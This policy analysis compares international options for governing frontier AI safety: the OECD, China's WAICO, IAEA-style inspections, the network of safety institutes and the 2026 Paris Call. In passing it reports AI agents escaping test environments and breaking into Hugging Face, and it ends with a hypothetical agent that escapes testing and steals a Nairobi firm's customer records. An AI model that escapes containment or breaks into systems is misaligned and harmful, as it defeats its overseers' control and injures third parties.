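By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea reported in both years. No Chinese organisation has reported, and neither Meta nor xAI appears by name.

In May 2026, OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a report on the site, and the French developer Mistral AI was among those without one. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but now accepts them until 15 January 2027.

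The OECD does not review, screen or verify the reports before it publishes them, and the organisations are responsible for their accuracy. An analysis of the answers can therefore show how many companies claim to test for a risk, but not how many do so or how well. This gap is serious for frontier models because the UN panel has complained that safety work depends too much on what developers choose to disclose.

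The OECD redesigned the framework largely to attract small and medium-sized companies. The redesign may spread good habits, but it won't reveal more about the few developers whose models could cause the most harm. A frontier-safety body would need fewer but much more detailed reports, and staff who could ask for the evidence behind them.

### Incident reporting

The OECD's work on incidents is closer to what such a body would do. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's website, links to an October 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor about agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that escaped their test environments. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries can adapt the framework to their own laws, but it does not require anyone to report.

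A monitor that relies on news can find only incidents that somebody has made public. The research organisation GovAI points out that the public learned of this year's incidents only because companies, victims, independent researchers or government testers disclosed them. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

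The OECD covers California and most of the EU, so it would be a sensible place to agree on common thresholds and a shared form. The governments concerned could then write them into existing rules. This would be a smaller task than the one proposed in the September call, but it would not need a new treaty or China's consent.

### A role in frontier safety

The OECD has no comparable role in testing frontier models. It says its plans for 2026 included further analysis of AI agents, wider use of the Hiroshima reports and a policy toolkit it is developing with countries outside GPAI, all of which are advisory tasks.

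In 2024, Pouget and colleagues named the OECD as one of three candidates to publish the annual scientific report on advanced AI, along with the network of AI safety institutes and the International Science Council. They thought the OECD had a strong record of similar work but was "somewhat exclusive". Britain has kept the report's secretariat, so the OECD has not taken on this role.

In October 2026, a former OECD chief of staff recommended several bodies with OECD roots as models for an AI institution, but did not propose placing it in the OECD. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes the most useful of them, the group that monitors the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Members assess whether each country has made it a crime to bribe foreign officials and whether it enforces the law. They approve each assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot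 block criticism of itself. Countries may use different legal methods if the results are comparable.

Such reviews have influenced British law. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into alleged bribes for arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The other members criticised that decision and Britain's outdated law, and Parliament passed a much stricter act in 2010. The United States has been harder to influence. In February 2025, President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, and prosecutors later resumed work under narrower guidelines.

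Reviewers could examine whether a country's AI regulator has the staff, legal powers and access to inspect a frontier developer. OECD officials have organised such reviews for decades in economics, education and the environment, so they would need AI specialists but could use their existing method. Consensus minus one would not help members agree on a safety standard, however, because the United States could still block the text, or abstain and remain outside it.

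A small membership is therefore less of an advantage than it appears. The United States has most of the computing power for AI, so an OECD standard could cover most frontier developers without China. But the United States would have to consent, and it can refuse as easily among the OECD's 38 members as among the UN's 193. The OECD's main advantage is that its other members are mostly rich democracies with capable regulators, which should make the details easier to settle once the United States agrees.

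India's absence from the OECD matters less than China's, because India is a full member of GPAI and chaired it in 2024. China would need the consent of every member, including the United States, to join GPAI. The Chinese government also has little reason to trust a partnership that the United States joined partly to isolate it. A new body with a secretariat hosted by the OECD could admit China, as the Financial Action Task Force did, but its founders would have to decide this at the start.

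### The contest over tax

Many governments see the OECD as a club of rich countries, and the dispute over corporate tax shows how far they will go to bypass it. In 2016 the OECD and the G20 opened their talks on tax avoidance to other countries through the Inclusive Framework. They promised the newcomers an "equal footing", a phrase GPAI now uses too. The group has grown to more than 145 jurisdictions, according to the tax research body IBFD.

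Most of its members agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals. If a company pays less than that in one country, its home country can collect the difference. If the home country does not, other countries where the company operates can collect it. A tax haven therefore gains little by staying out, and the rule can in principle apply to a company whose own government refuses to take part.

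The United States defeated that last feature. Trump withdrew American support as soon as he returned to office in 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rule to American companies. In June the G7 agreed to exempt multinationals headquartered in the United States, on the ground that the country has its own minimum taxes. The tax scholar Waris (2026) points out in *Africa is writing the global tax rules* that the world's largest group of multinationals is now outside the deal's main enforcement mechanism.

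By then, poorer countries had started to move the subject to the UN. Rich countries had set the agenda before the Inclusive Framework opened, and newcomers had to accept measures they had not written. Nigeria was one of four members that refused to sign the 2021 deal. In 2023, on behalf of the African Group, it proposed a resolution to begin work on a UN tax convention, and UN members approved the resolution by 125 votes to 48. Most wealthy countries voted against it.

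Formal negotiations began in 2025. The United States walked out of the opening session, but the other rich countries stayed. Waris, who supports the convention, says the EU and Britain are trying to narrow what it would cover. The sixth round of talks was under way in Nairobi in early December 2026. Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* reports that governments plan to vote on the text in September 2027 and can adopt it by a simple majority.

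Broader participation at the UN has not yet produced stronger rules. When the first drafts of the UN tax treaty came out in July 2026, Greenpeace complained that they contained no minimum tax on multinational profits, according to Common Dreams' *Noting ‘Trillions Within Reach,’ Campaigners Demand Justice at UN's Global Tax Treaty*. Dozens of countries have written the OECD's minimum tax into law, though it has a large exemption. Valori also cites experts who fear a "tax jungle" in which poorer countries apply one set of rules and richer countries another.

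### What carries over to AI

As in the tax talks, OECD members wrote GPAI's principles before other countries joined. A country must accept these AI Principles to become a member. It can then help decide what GPAI does next, but Nigeria had that opportunity on tax and still preferred to start again at the UN. An OECD body on frontier safety would need to bring in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia while the first standard is still a draft. The policy toolkit, which the OECD is writing with outsiders, is a better precedent for this than the Principles.

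The United States could also win an exemption from a safety standard, as it did from the minimum tax. Other countries had already put the tax into law when it demanded special treatment, and they gave in because they feared retaliation. Exempting American developers from a safety standard would do even more damage, because it would leave out most of the frontier models the standard was meant to cover.

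The comparison with tax is weaker because most countries have less to lose from a safety standard. Tax rules decide which government gets the revenue, and almost every country hosts some multinational business that it would like to tax. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and they benefit if a model is safe whether or not they helped write the test. They would probably accept a technical standard from a small group more readily than a tax formula. They are less likely to accept OECD rules on who pays for damage or which countries get access to models, because those rules would divide costs and benefits among countries.

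Late enforcement also works better for tax than for AI safety. A tax office can still collect a missing payment from a company's local branch a year later. If a government learns of an unsafe AI test in another country a year after it happened, it can demand compensation but cannot undo a resulting break-in at its hospitals.

The OECD also had decades to establish itself in tax before the UN became a serious rival. In AI, the UN already has a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, which countries that dislike an OECD standard could use to build an alternative. Opponents in the General Assembly could not count on a two-thirds rule to block a UN convention. If negotiators copied the simple-majority rule from the tax talks, a bloc like the one behind Russia's AI resolution in November could adopt a convention over Western objections.

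## Creating a standalone organisation

Founders who want neither the UN's rules nor the OECD's can start a standalone organisation, but they have to supply everything a host would have provided. China has already started one for AI. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution in the Call for Control to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Anews reported.

### What the founders have to build

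Like a specialised agency, a standalone organisation begins with a treaty, which gives it legal personality. For example, the International Cocoa Organization's treaty, published by UNCTAD, allows it to sign contracts, own property and go to court.

The organisation also needs a headquarters agreement with its host country. Such an agreement usually protects staff from prosecution for their official work and bars the police from entering the offices or searching the files. This protection could matter a great deal if the organisation held test results on unreleased AI models, because a host government with AI companies of its own would have a strong reason to look at them. National courts normally cannot hear employees' complaints against such a body, so it also needs access to a tribunal that can. The IAEA uses the International Labour Organization's tribunal.

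Founders can tie a country's class of membership to how much money it gives. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, the treaty that set up a Seoul-based development body, creates two classes. A country is a contributing member if it gives at least $15 million over three years, or $10 million over the first two. Other countries can join as participating members. An AI organisation could use the same rule, and might also count computing power or access to models as a contribution.

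The founders can also choose a voting rule that suits the problem. In the International Cocoa Organization, exporting countries and importing countries hold 1,000 votes each as groups. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each group, so neither group can outvote the other. An AI organisation could divide its votes between countries that develop frontier models and countries that only use them. The UN General Assembly and the OECD Council could not easily adopt such a rule.

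A treaty can require particular countries to ratify it before it takes effect. The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by the United States and China. That would ensure the safety organisation included frontier developers, but it would also let either country prevent the organisation from starting.

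Founding states sometimes limit their own obligations when they ratify a treaty. When China ratified the convention on the International Organization for Mediation, a standalone body in Hong Kong for settling disputes, it declared that it would not bring its World Trade Organization disputes there (IOMed, 2025). The negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide whether a country may exclude some of its laboratories by a similar declaration.

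### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based there. Under the agreement, it should uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, advance cooperation on AI and help keep AI safe, fair and beneficial (Gokce, 2026).

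According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the WAICO agreement provides for only two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chair at an annual plenary, taking geographical balance into account. Magliveras found no details of the chair's powers and presumes that the Council's rules of procedure will supply them. WAICO has no separate organ for science or inspections, so it does not yet resemble either a scientific panel or the IAEA.

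Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* says Waico aims to encourage its members to cooperate on AI standards and safety frameworks, which is a much weaker role than imposing them. The Business Times' *Waico* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority.

If members train their officials on Chinese systems and then write the same technical requirements into public contracts, those requirements could spread without a binding rule. Members could also agree on positions before votes at ISO and IEC, where several dozen countries voting together could pass or block a draft.

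China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the decision Xinhua published. Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that preparations to set up the organisation were continuing (Yicai, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Vesti.ru, 2026).

It is unclear whether the agreement has entered into force. Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November as the date for the agreement in one sentence and for the Russian government's decree in another. The second seems more likely, because Russia's acceptance would not normally bind the other signatories.

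### Who joined and who stayed out

The 29 founders include 12 Asian and 10 African countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Viet Nam, signed at the end of July (Qianlong, 2026), and the total had reached 38 by November.

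The United States, the other G7 countries, the EU members and India did not join. In South-East Asia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were founders, while Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines were not. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the split in South-East Asia to different development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partners rather than to a clear division into camps.

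Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa among WAICO's founders. All three also endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call two months later, so they evidently do not see the two projects as rivals. WAICO promises training and technology, while the call is for oversight of models that companies in other countries build, so a government that needs both has no reason to choose between them until it has to.

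### Two readings of WAICO

Supporters present WAICO as a forum for countries that other groups left out. Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, argues that the Global Partnership on AI focuses more on the risks of advanced models, whereas most WAICO members build no such models and first need the means to build, use and govern AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that every nation needs a seat at the table.

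Xiong's contrast fits most of the founders, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia already belonged to the Global Partnership on AI when they signed.

A study from before the signing tried to measure the gap that WAICO would fill. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI institutions and texts. They gave each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles and combined five of the scores:

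orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's panel and dialogue together scored 0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2. Apart from China's own 2023 initiative, which was only a declaration, WAICO was the only case that both scored this far towards sovereignty and development and was open to any state, whatever its political values. This supports the view that WAICO offers something new. But the formula subtracts safety from development, so an organisation that took both equally seriously would score near zero, the same as one that cared about neither. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the team scored WAICO on what China had announced because the organisation had not done anything yet.

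Critics see WAICO as an instrument of Chinese influence. Expansión's *WAICO* (2026) places the organisation in a series of China-backed institutions that put state sovereignty above other principles. It argues that such bodies leave less room for international pressure on governments that violate their citizens' rights, and that members may become dependent on China for technology and money. It also warns that rival Chinese and American groupings could produce separate standards for AI safety and for liability when AI causes damage.

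China has a strong position in WAICO because it proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps the official copy of the treaty. Other countries can still join for their own benefit, even if China also gains influence. The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI partly for influence too. The more important questions are whether the other members can outvote China and whether they depend on it for the budget. In June, Guey and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet defined who would pay or who would decide.

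The benefits are modest so far. China has pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if all the places went to the other 37 signatories, each would get about 27 a year. That could noticeably strengthen a small regulator but would not give a country an AI industry.

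WAICO could still be useful for safety by collecting incident reports from countries that do not trust the OECD, or by helping members test Chinese models in their own languages. A good early sign would be a published evaluation that found a serious fault in a Chinese model. However, WAICO cannot set rules for all frontier developers, because the United States, which has most of them, is not a member.

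### How the IAEA works

The IAEA includes the rival powers whose absence weakens WAICO. It has about 180 members, including the United States, China and Russia, and its headquarters are in neutral Austria. Its statute took effect in 1957.

All members of the International Atomic Energy Agency meet once a year in a General Conference, but a board of 35 countries takes most of the important decisions. The outgoing board designates 13 of its successors, mainly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the countries with the most expertise nearly always have a seat. The General Conference elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. Each country on the board has one vote. The budget needs a two-thirds majority and most other decisions need a simple majority, so no single country can veto a decision.

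The IAEA writes safety standards for reactors, waste and radiation. These bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists, but governments decide whether to adopt them for everything else. Most people who call for "an IAEA for AI" probably don't realise how similar the agency is to ISO in this respect.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's stronger powers come from safeguards, the checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Countries accept full inspections by signing a safeguards agreement, separately from joining the agency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires such an agreement of every party without nuclear weapons.

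Under such an agreement, the country reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the sites, measure the material and compare the results with the country's report. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has tampered with the material. The agency uses fixed thresholds, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

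Accounts of this kind cannot reveal a site that a government has never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency then drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. More than 140 countries have brought one into force.

The five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose, and their weapons programmes are exempt. Inspectors therefore examine Japan's nuclear industry far more thoroughly than America's or China's.

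The IAEA is autonomous, not a UN specialised agency. Its members choose its board, budget and director general without the UN's approval. But under a 1957 agreement with the UN, it reports to the General Assembly every year and to the Security Council when a case affects international peace and security. If the board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it has to inform the General Assembly and the Security Council, the only UN body that can order sanctions.

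In September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. It reported the case to the Security Council the following February, and the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. No country could veto the board's finding, but any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed the sanctions. An AI agency that reported to the Security Council in the same way could publish a finding against an American or Chinese laboratory, but the Council would almost certainly not punish either country.

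Inspections on this scale are expensive. The IAEA has roughly 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. An AI agency would have far fewer sites to visit, though each inspector would probably cost more.

### A proposal for an International AI Agency

The most detailed attempt to transfer this model to AI relies on computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency with a double mandate like the IAEA's. It would spread the benefits of AI and also develop safeguards and monitor whether countries follow them. (He finished the paper in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025.)

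National regulation would come first. Companies would notify their government before they train a frontier model, describe how they protect it from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Later, regulators could require approval before training or release. The international agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems.

Belfield proposes building the agency in stages. First, AI safety institutes would run joint evaluations and develop their existing network, and governments would negotiate safeguards at the AI summits. Monitoring would follow, and eventually trial inspections of data centres.

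Auditors could look for secret training by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not solve the puzzle in time might be in use for an unreported training run. This check would protect trade secrets because the auditors would not see what the chip was computing.

A Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same role as the NPT. Countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and random audits would check whether it was still where its owner claimed. Trager and colleagues propose a similar certification scheme, but Belfield's agency would go further by eventually adding international inspections to the national ones.

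The proposal was based partly on an American executive order that required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which weakens the proposal because an agency that harmonises national rules can do little in a country that has hardly any.

### The objections to the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collects the usual objections to the comparison. Nabil raised two of them against an AI agency under the UN: private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about the danger. A more basic problem is that people can copy software.

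IAEA-style accounting does not work for finished AI models. An inspector can detect the theft of plutonium because the owner has less of it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. An inspector who found every file in place would still not know whether copies existed elsewhere. Once a company has published the weights, guarding them no longer prevents copying.

It could work for chips, which are physical objects that can't easily be copied. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. But he admits that his plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Counting chips also shows only where a dangerous model could be trained or run. Knowing the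 location of every chip at OpenAI would not have revealed that the company's agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

The role of private companies is a weaker objection. Private utilities own most of Japan's reactors, but the IAEA can inspect them because the Japanese government has accepted that duty. The agency has also dealt with trade secrets. In the early 1980s, it and the countries developing uranium centrifuges agreed on short-notice visits to the halls where the machines run. Inspectors could check that a plant was not making weapons-grade uranium, but were not allowed to study the centrifuge design. Testers could similarly examine an AI model on the company's own computers without taking a copy.

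AI companies are unusual in how much more they know about their technology than their governments do. The United States built nuclear weapons before it had a civilian nuclear industry, so its officials understood the technology they were regulating. An AI agency would have to learn much of what it needs to know from the companies it inspects, at least at first.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments do not share a view of the danger. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to the same study, the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The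 American and Chinese governments have no comparable understanding about AI. They have agreed to talk about incidents, which is useful but far from accepting inspections.

The IAEA itself started before that understanding existed. It opened 13 years before the NPT took effect, to promote civilian nuclear energy and check a limited amount of material. Governments later gave it wider inspection duties. An AI agency could similarly begin with joint tests and incident reports, as long as its treaty allowed members to add inspections without founding a new organisation.

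Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it also shows which policies will fail. AI negotiators should not copy the division between nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. Nuclear inspectors mainly try to stop more countries from getting the bomb, so it makes some sense for them to concentrate on countries without it. In AI, the serious incidents of 2026 happened at leading American companies. An agency that inspected Kenya and Brazil thoroughly but let the United States and China choose which of their sites it could inspect would miss most of the danger.

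A standalone organisation could keep several other parts of the model: a separate treaty, a board with seats for the most advanced countries but no vetoes, inspections that protect trade secrets, and a duty to report to the UN. It could also keep the exchange of benefits for oversight, since many countries want chips and access to AI models.

But Belfield's chip agreement would have to avoid the Baruch Plan's mistake. The Chinese government could easily see a certification system as the existing American export controls under an international name. It would be more likely to take the offer seriously if inspectors visited American data centres first.

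## Dividing the work among several bodies

Governments may not need a single AI agency, because existing organisations already do parts of the work. Governments could give each one a clearer task and make them share what they learn. Singapore's foreign minister suggested something similar when he paired the ITU with the atomic energy agency. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call in November 2026 wrote that no single state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks, and they did not create a new body.

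Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions, none of which is in charge of the others. AI already has a large one. Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Geith and others of more than a hundred institutions, which were concentrated in Europe and differed only weakly in function. Governments that want a real division of labour would therefore have to create it deliberately.

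### Central or fragmented governance

Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared the two approaches in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. The considerations they weighed do not all favour the same side.

A central body would have more political influence than several separate ones, but only if the important countries join. Environmental policy is split among many treaties, and negotiators have sometimes left trade penalties out of them because they feared a conflict with the much stronger World Trade Organization. Separate AI bodies have a similar weakness, because a company that dislikes advice from one can point out that the others have not asked for the same thing.

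Centralisation is also more efficient, especially for small countries. Barbados, for example, cannot easily send specialists to the ITU, ISO, the UN Global Dialogue and every summit. If a single organisation did this work, Barbados would need only one delegation, and a company would fill in one incident form instead of several.

The main argument against a single central organisation is that it can be slow. The first round of post-war tariff talks, among 23 countries, took less than a year in 1947, while the Uruguay Round, among more than 120, lasted from 1986 to 1994. Members of a central organisation may also be unable to change its founding rules when the problem changes. If several bodies divide the work, one can continue while another is stuck.

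Strict rules discourage some countries from joining, so a body that wants every country to join tends to adopt weak ones. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement avoided binding emission targets partly so that the American president could join without Senate approval. Separate groups of willing countries can set stricter rules and admit others later. This advantage is smaller than usual for frontier AI, because the countries most likely to refuse strict rules are also the ones that build the models.

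When several bodies cover a subject, governments and companies can work through whichever one suits them best. In the 1980s, rich countries moved talks on patents and copyright from a UN agency into trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter protection. Something similar has happened in technical standards. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), some major American companies dropped out of the ITU's work amid criticism that its procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals.

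Forum shopping can also help the weaker side. Campaigners against landmines gave up on stalled disarmament talks in the 1990s and won a ban through a separate treaty. Cihon, Maas and Kemp therefore saw benefits in it as well as drawbacks. They thought a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but an inadequate one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and advised watching whether the separate bodies begin to organise themselves.

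### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the best evidence that separate bodies can work together. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It did not need a treaty, and each member pays for its own work.

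In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The original mission had included research on risks, common testing methods and help for countries at every level of development. The new remit concentrates on how to measure and evaluate advanced AI. Britain and the United States had already taken the word "safety" out of the names of their own institutes. The network's new name and remit probably made it easier for the American government to stay, but they also moved the network further from deciding what is safe enough.

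The members have run several joint tests. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model on academic knowledge, answering from a given text without inventing facts, and working in several languages. Small differences in how they set up the tests affected the scores.

Singapore led a second exercise, which tested whether two models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. The testers also used an AI model to grade the answers, but its grades differed from those of human graders often enough that people still had to check them.

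A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. One part tested whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and the other tested their hacking skills. Results changed with settings such as the number of attempts an agent was allowed. Testers also had to read the steps an agent took, because it could take a forbidden action and still reach an acceptable final result.

These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so no model passed or failed. They are useful groundwork for a standard because ten governments learned that they could get different numbers when testing the same model. The governments could start fixing this without first agreeing on how much risk to accept.

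### Three models for writing standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes using the institutes to link several groups of countries that write standards. It rates each group on responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise a standard), legitimacy and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
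|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, ten rich democracies and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| The worldwide membership of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside |

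The three groups could work at the same time. The Seoul signatories are likely to accept similar levels of risk, so they could work on thresholds. The United States and China do not trust each other, but each would benefit if the other had a plan for responding to an AI system that gets out of human control. The institutes would take part in all three groups and keep the results consistent.

The last example in the table, interpretability, seems poorly suited to the worldwide group, which has little expertise and a slow procedure. The same paper cites an American government plan that lists interpretability among the subjects that still need basic research before anyone can standardise them. A common incident form would suit the group better, because incidents can harm any country.

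The institutes also have less influence than the proposal needs. The proposal relies on their technical skill and official standing, but each answers to a national government that can rename it, cut its budget or change its priorities. In 2025 China set up its own counterpart, a network of research organisations, so the two sides at least have people who could meet.

### A treaty run by the institutes

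Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would give the network much stronger powers. Two of the three work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction. The treaty the three proposed in March 2025 would require rigorous oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would check the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. The network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

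This is a middle way between a central agency and a loose set of bodies, because one treaty would set the duties and national institutes would carry them out. Deciding where to set the threshold is still difficult. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took about 300 times the lowest figure but fell below the highest. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>, and the American executive order that Trump revoked used 10<sup>26</sup>.

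The threshold would also need regular revision. Under one proposal, governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Heim and Koessler, who study computing thresholds, think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. The institutes could probably manage that pace, but few parliaments would let foreign technicians decide several times a year which companies a treaty covers.

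The power to pause also raises the question of whether developers must prove that a system is safe or institutes must prove that it is dangerous. Some of the reviewed proposals want developers to prove safety, but Britain's institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe, so under that rule a strict institute might never let a pause end. If the institutes have to prove danger instead, they may find the proof too late.

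Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to get around this by designing tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Such a trial could justify a pause, but it would take time and cover only one danger.

Some of the proposals in the review still include a central body. They would allow development above a second threshold only in a joint international laboratory, and one would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations altogether.

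### The Paris statement

No government has come close to giving the institutes such powers. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is a better guide to what governments and companies will accept.

Accounts differ on who signed it. Libnanews (2026) counted seven companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten, along with six governments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone among the additions. The text stayed open for new signatures, which explains at least part of the difference. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although the American treasury secretary took part in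 the discussion (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

The wording differs too. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the things that urgently need results, but the Canadian text leaves the word out. This omission would matter to a government that hopes to turn the Call into an inspection system.

The signatories made promises on three subjects:

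- On evaluations, they will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will publish test results that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public directory, or "shared repository". It could hold test protocols, measuring tools and risk assessments. The text does not name anyone to run it.
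- On incidents, they "recognize the value" of classifying serious events in the same way and sharing information about them quickly. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The firmest promise is that developers will have a way to stop their models, including during training and internal use. That should cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The promise on incidents is much weaker, because the signatories agreed only to improve existing arrangements and consider a new one.

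They set no timetable or penalties. Libnanews noticed the same gap in the Élysée's announcement. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that it contains no shared limits on risk. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said he had no objection to the contents but they would never work without regulators to follow up.

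The signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For an American company operating in the United States, that authority is the American government, which did not sign. Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. The Call therefore coordinates existing national systems but adds little in countries that lack one.

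Britain plans to use the G20 as another forum for AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the prime minister wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He has asked for quick incident reporting and independent checks on developers, and the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But a developer could soon face similar, slightly differently worded requests from the Paris signatories, the G20, the OECD and the institutes' network.

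### The US–China dialogue

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States and China announced their own channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Axios reported that Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called them the China–US AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

Even if that exchange took place on time, the arrangement has the narrow purpose of helping two rivals find out quickly whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had a similar purpose, and it was not expected to investigate accidents or write safety rules. The dialogue does bring together the two governments whose companies build most frontier models, but other countries take no part in it and depend on what the two decide to tell them.

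### An agent breaks into a company abroad

Suppose a developer in California is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment, breaks into a payments company in Nairobi and copies customer records. Kenya is a good test case because it is unusually well connected. It belongs to the institutes' network, signed the September call and helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization.

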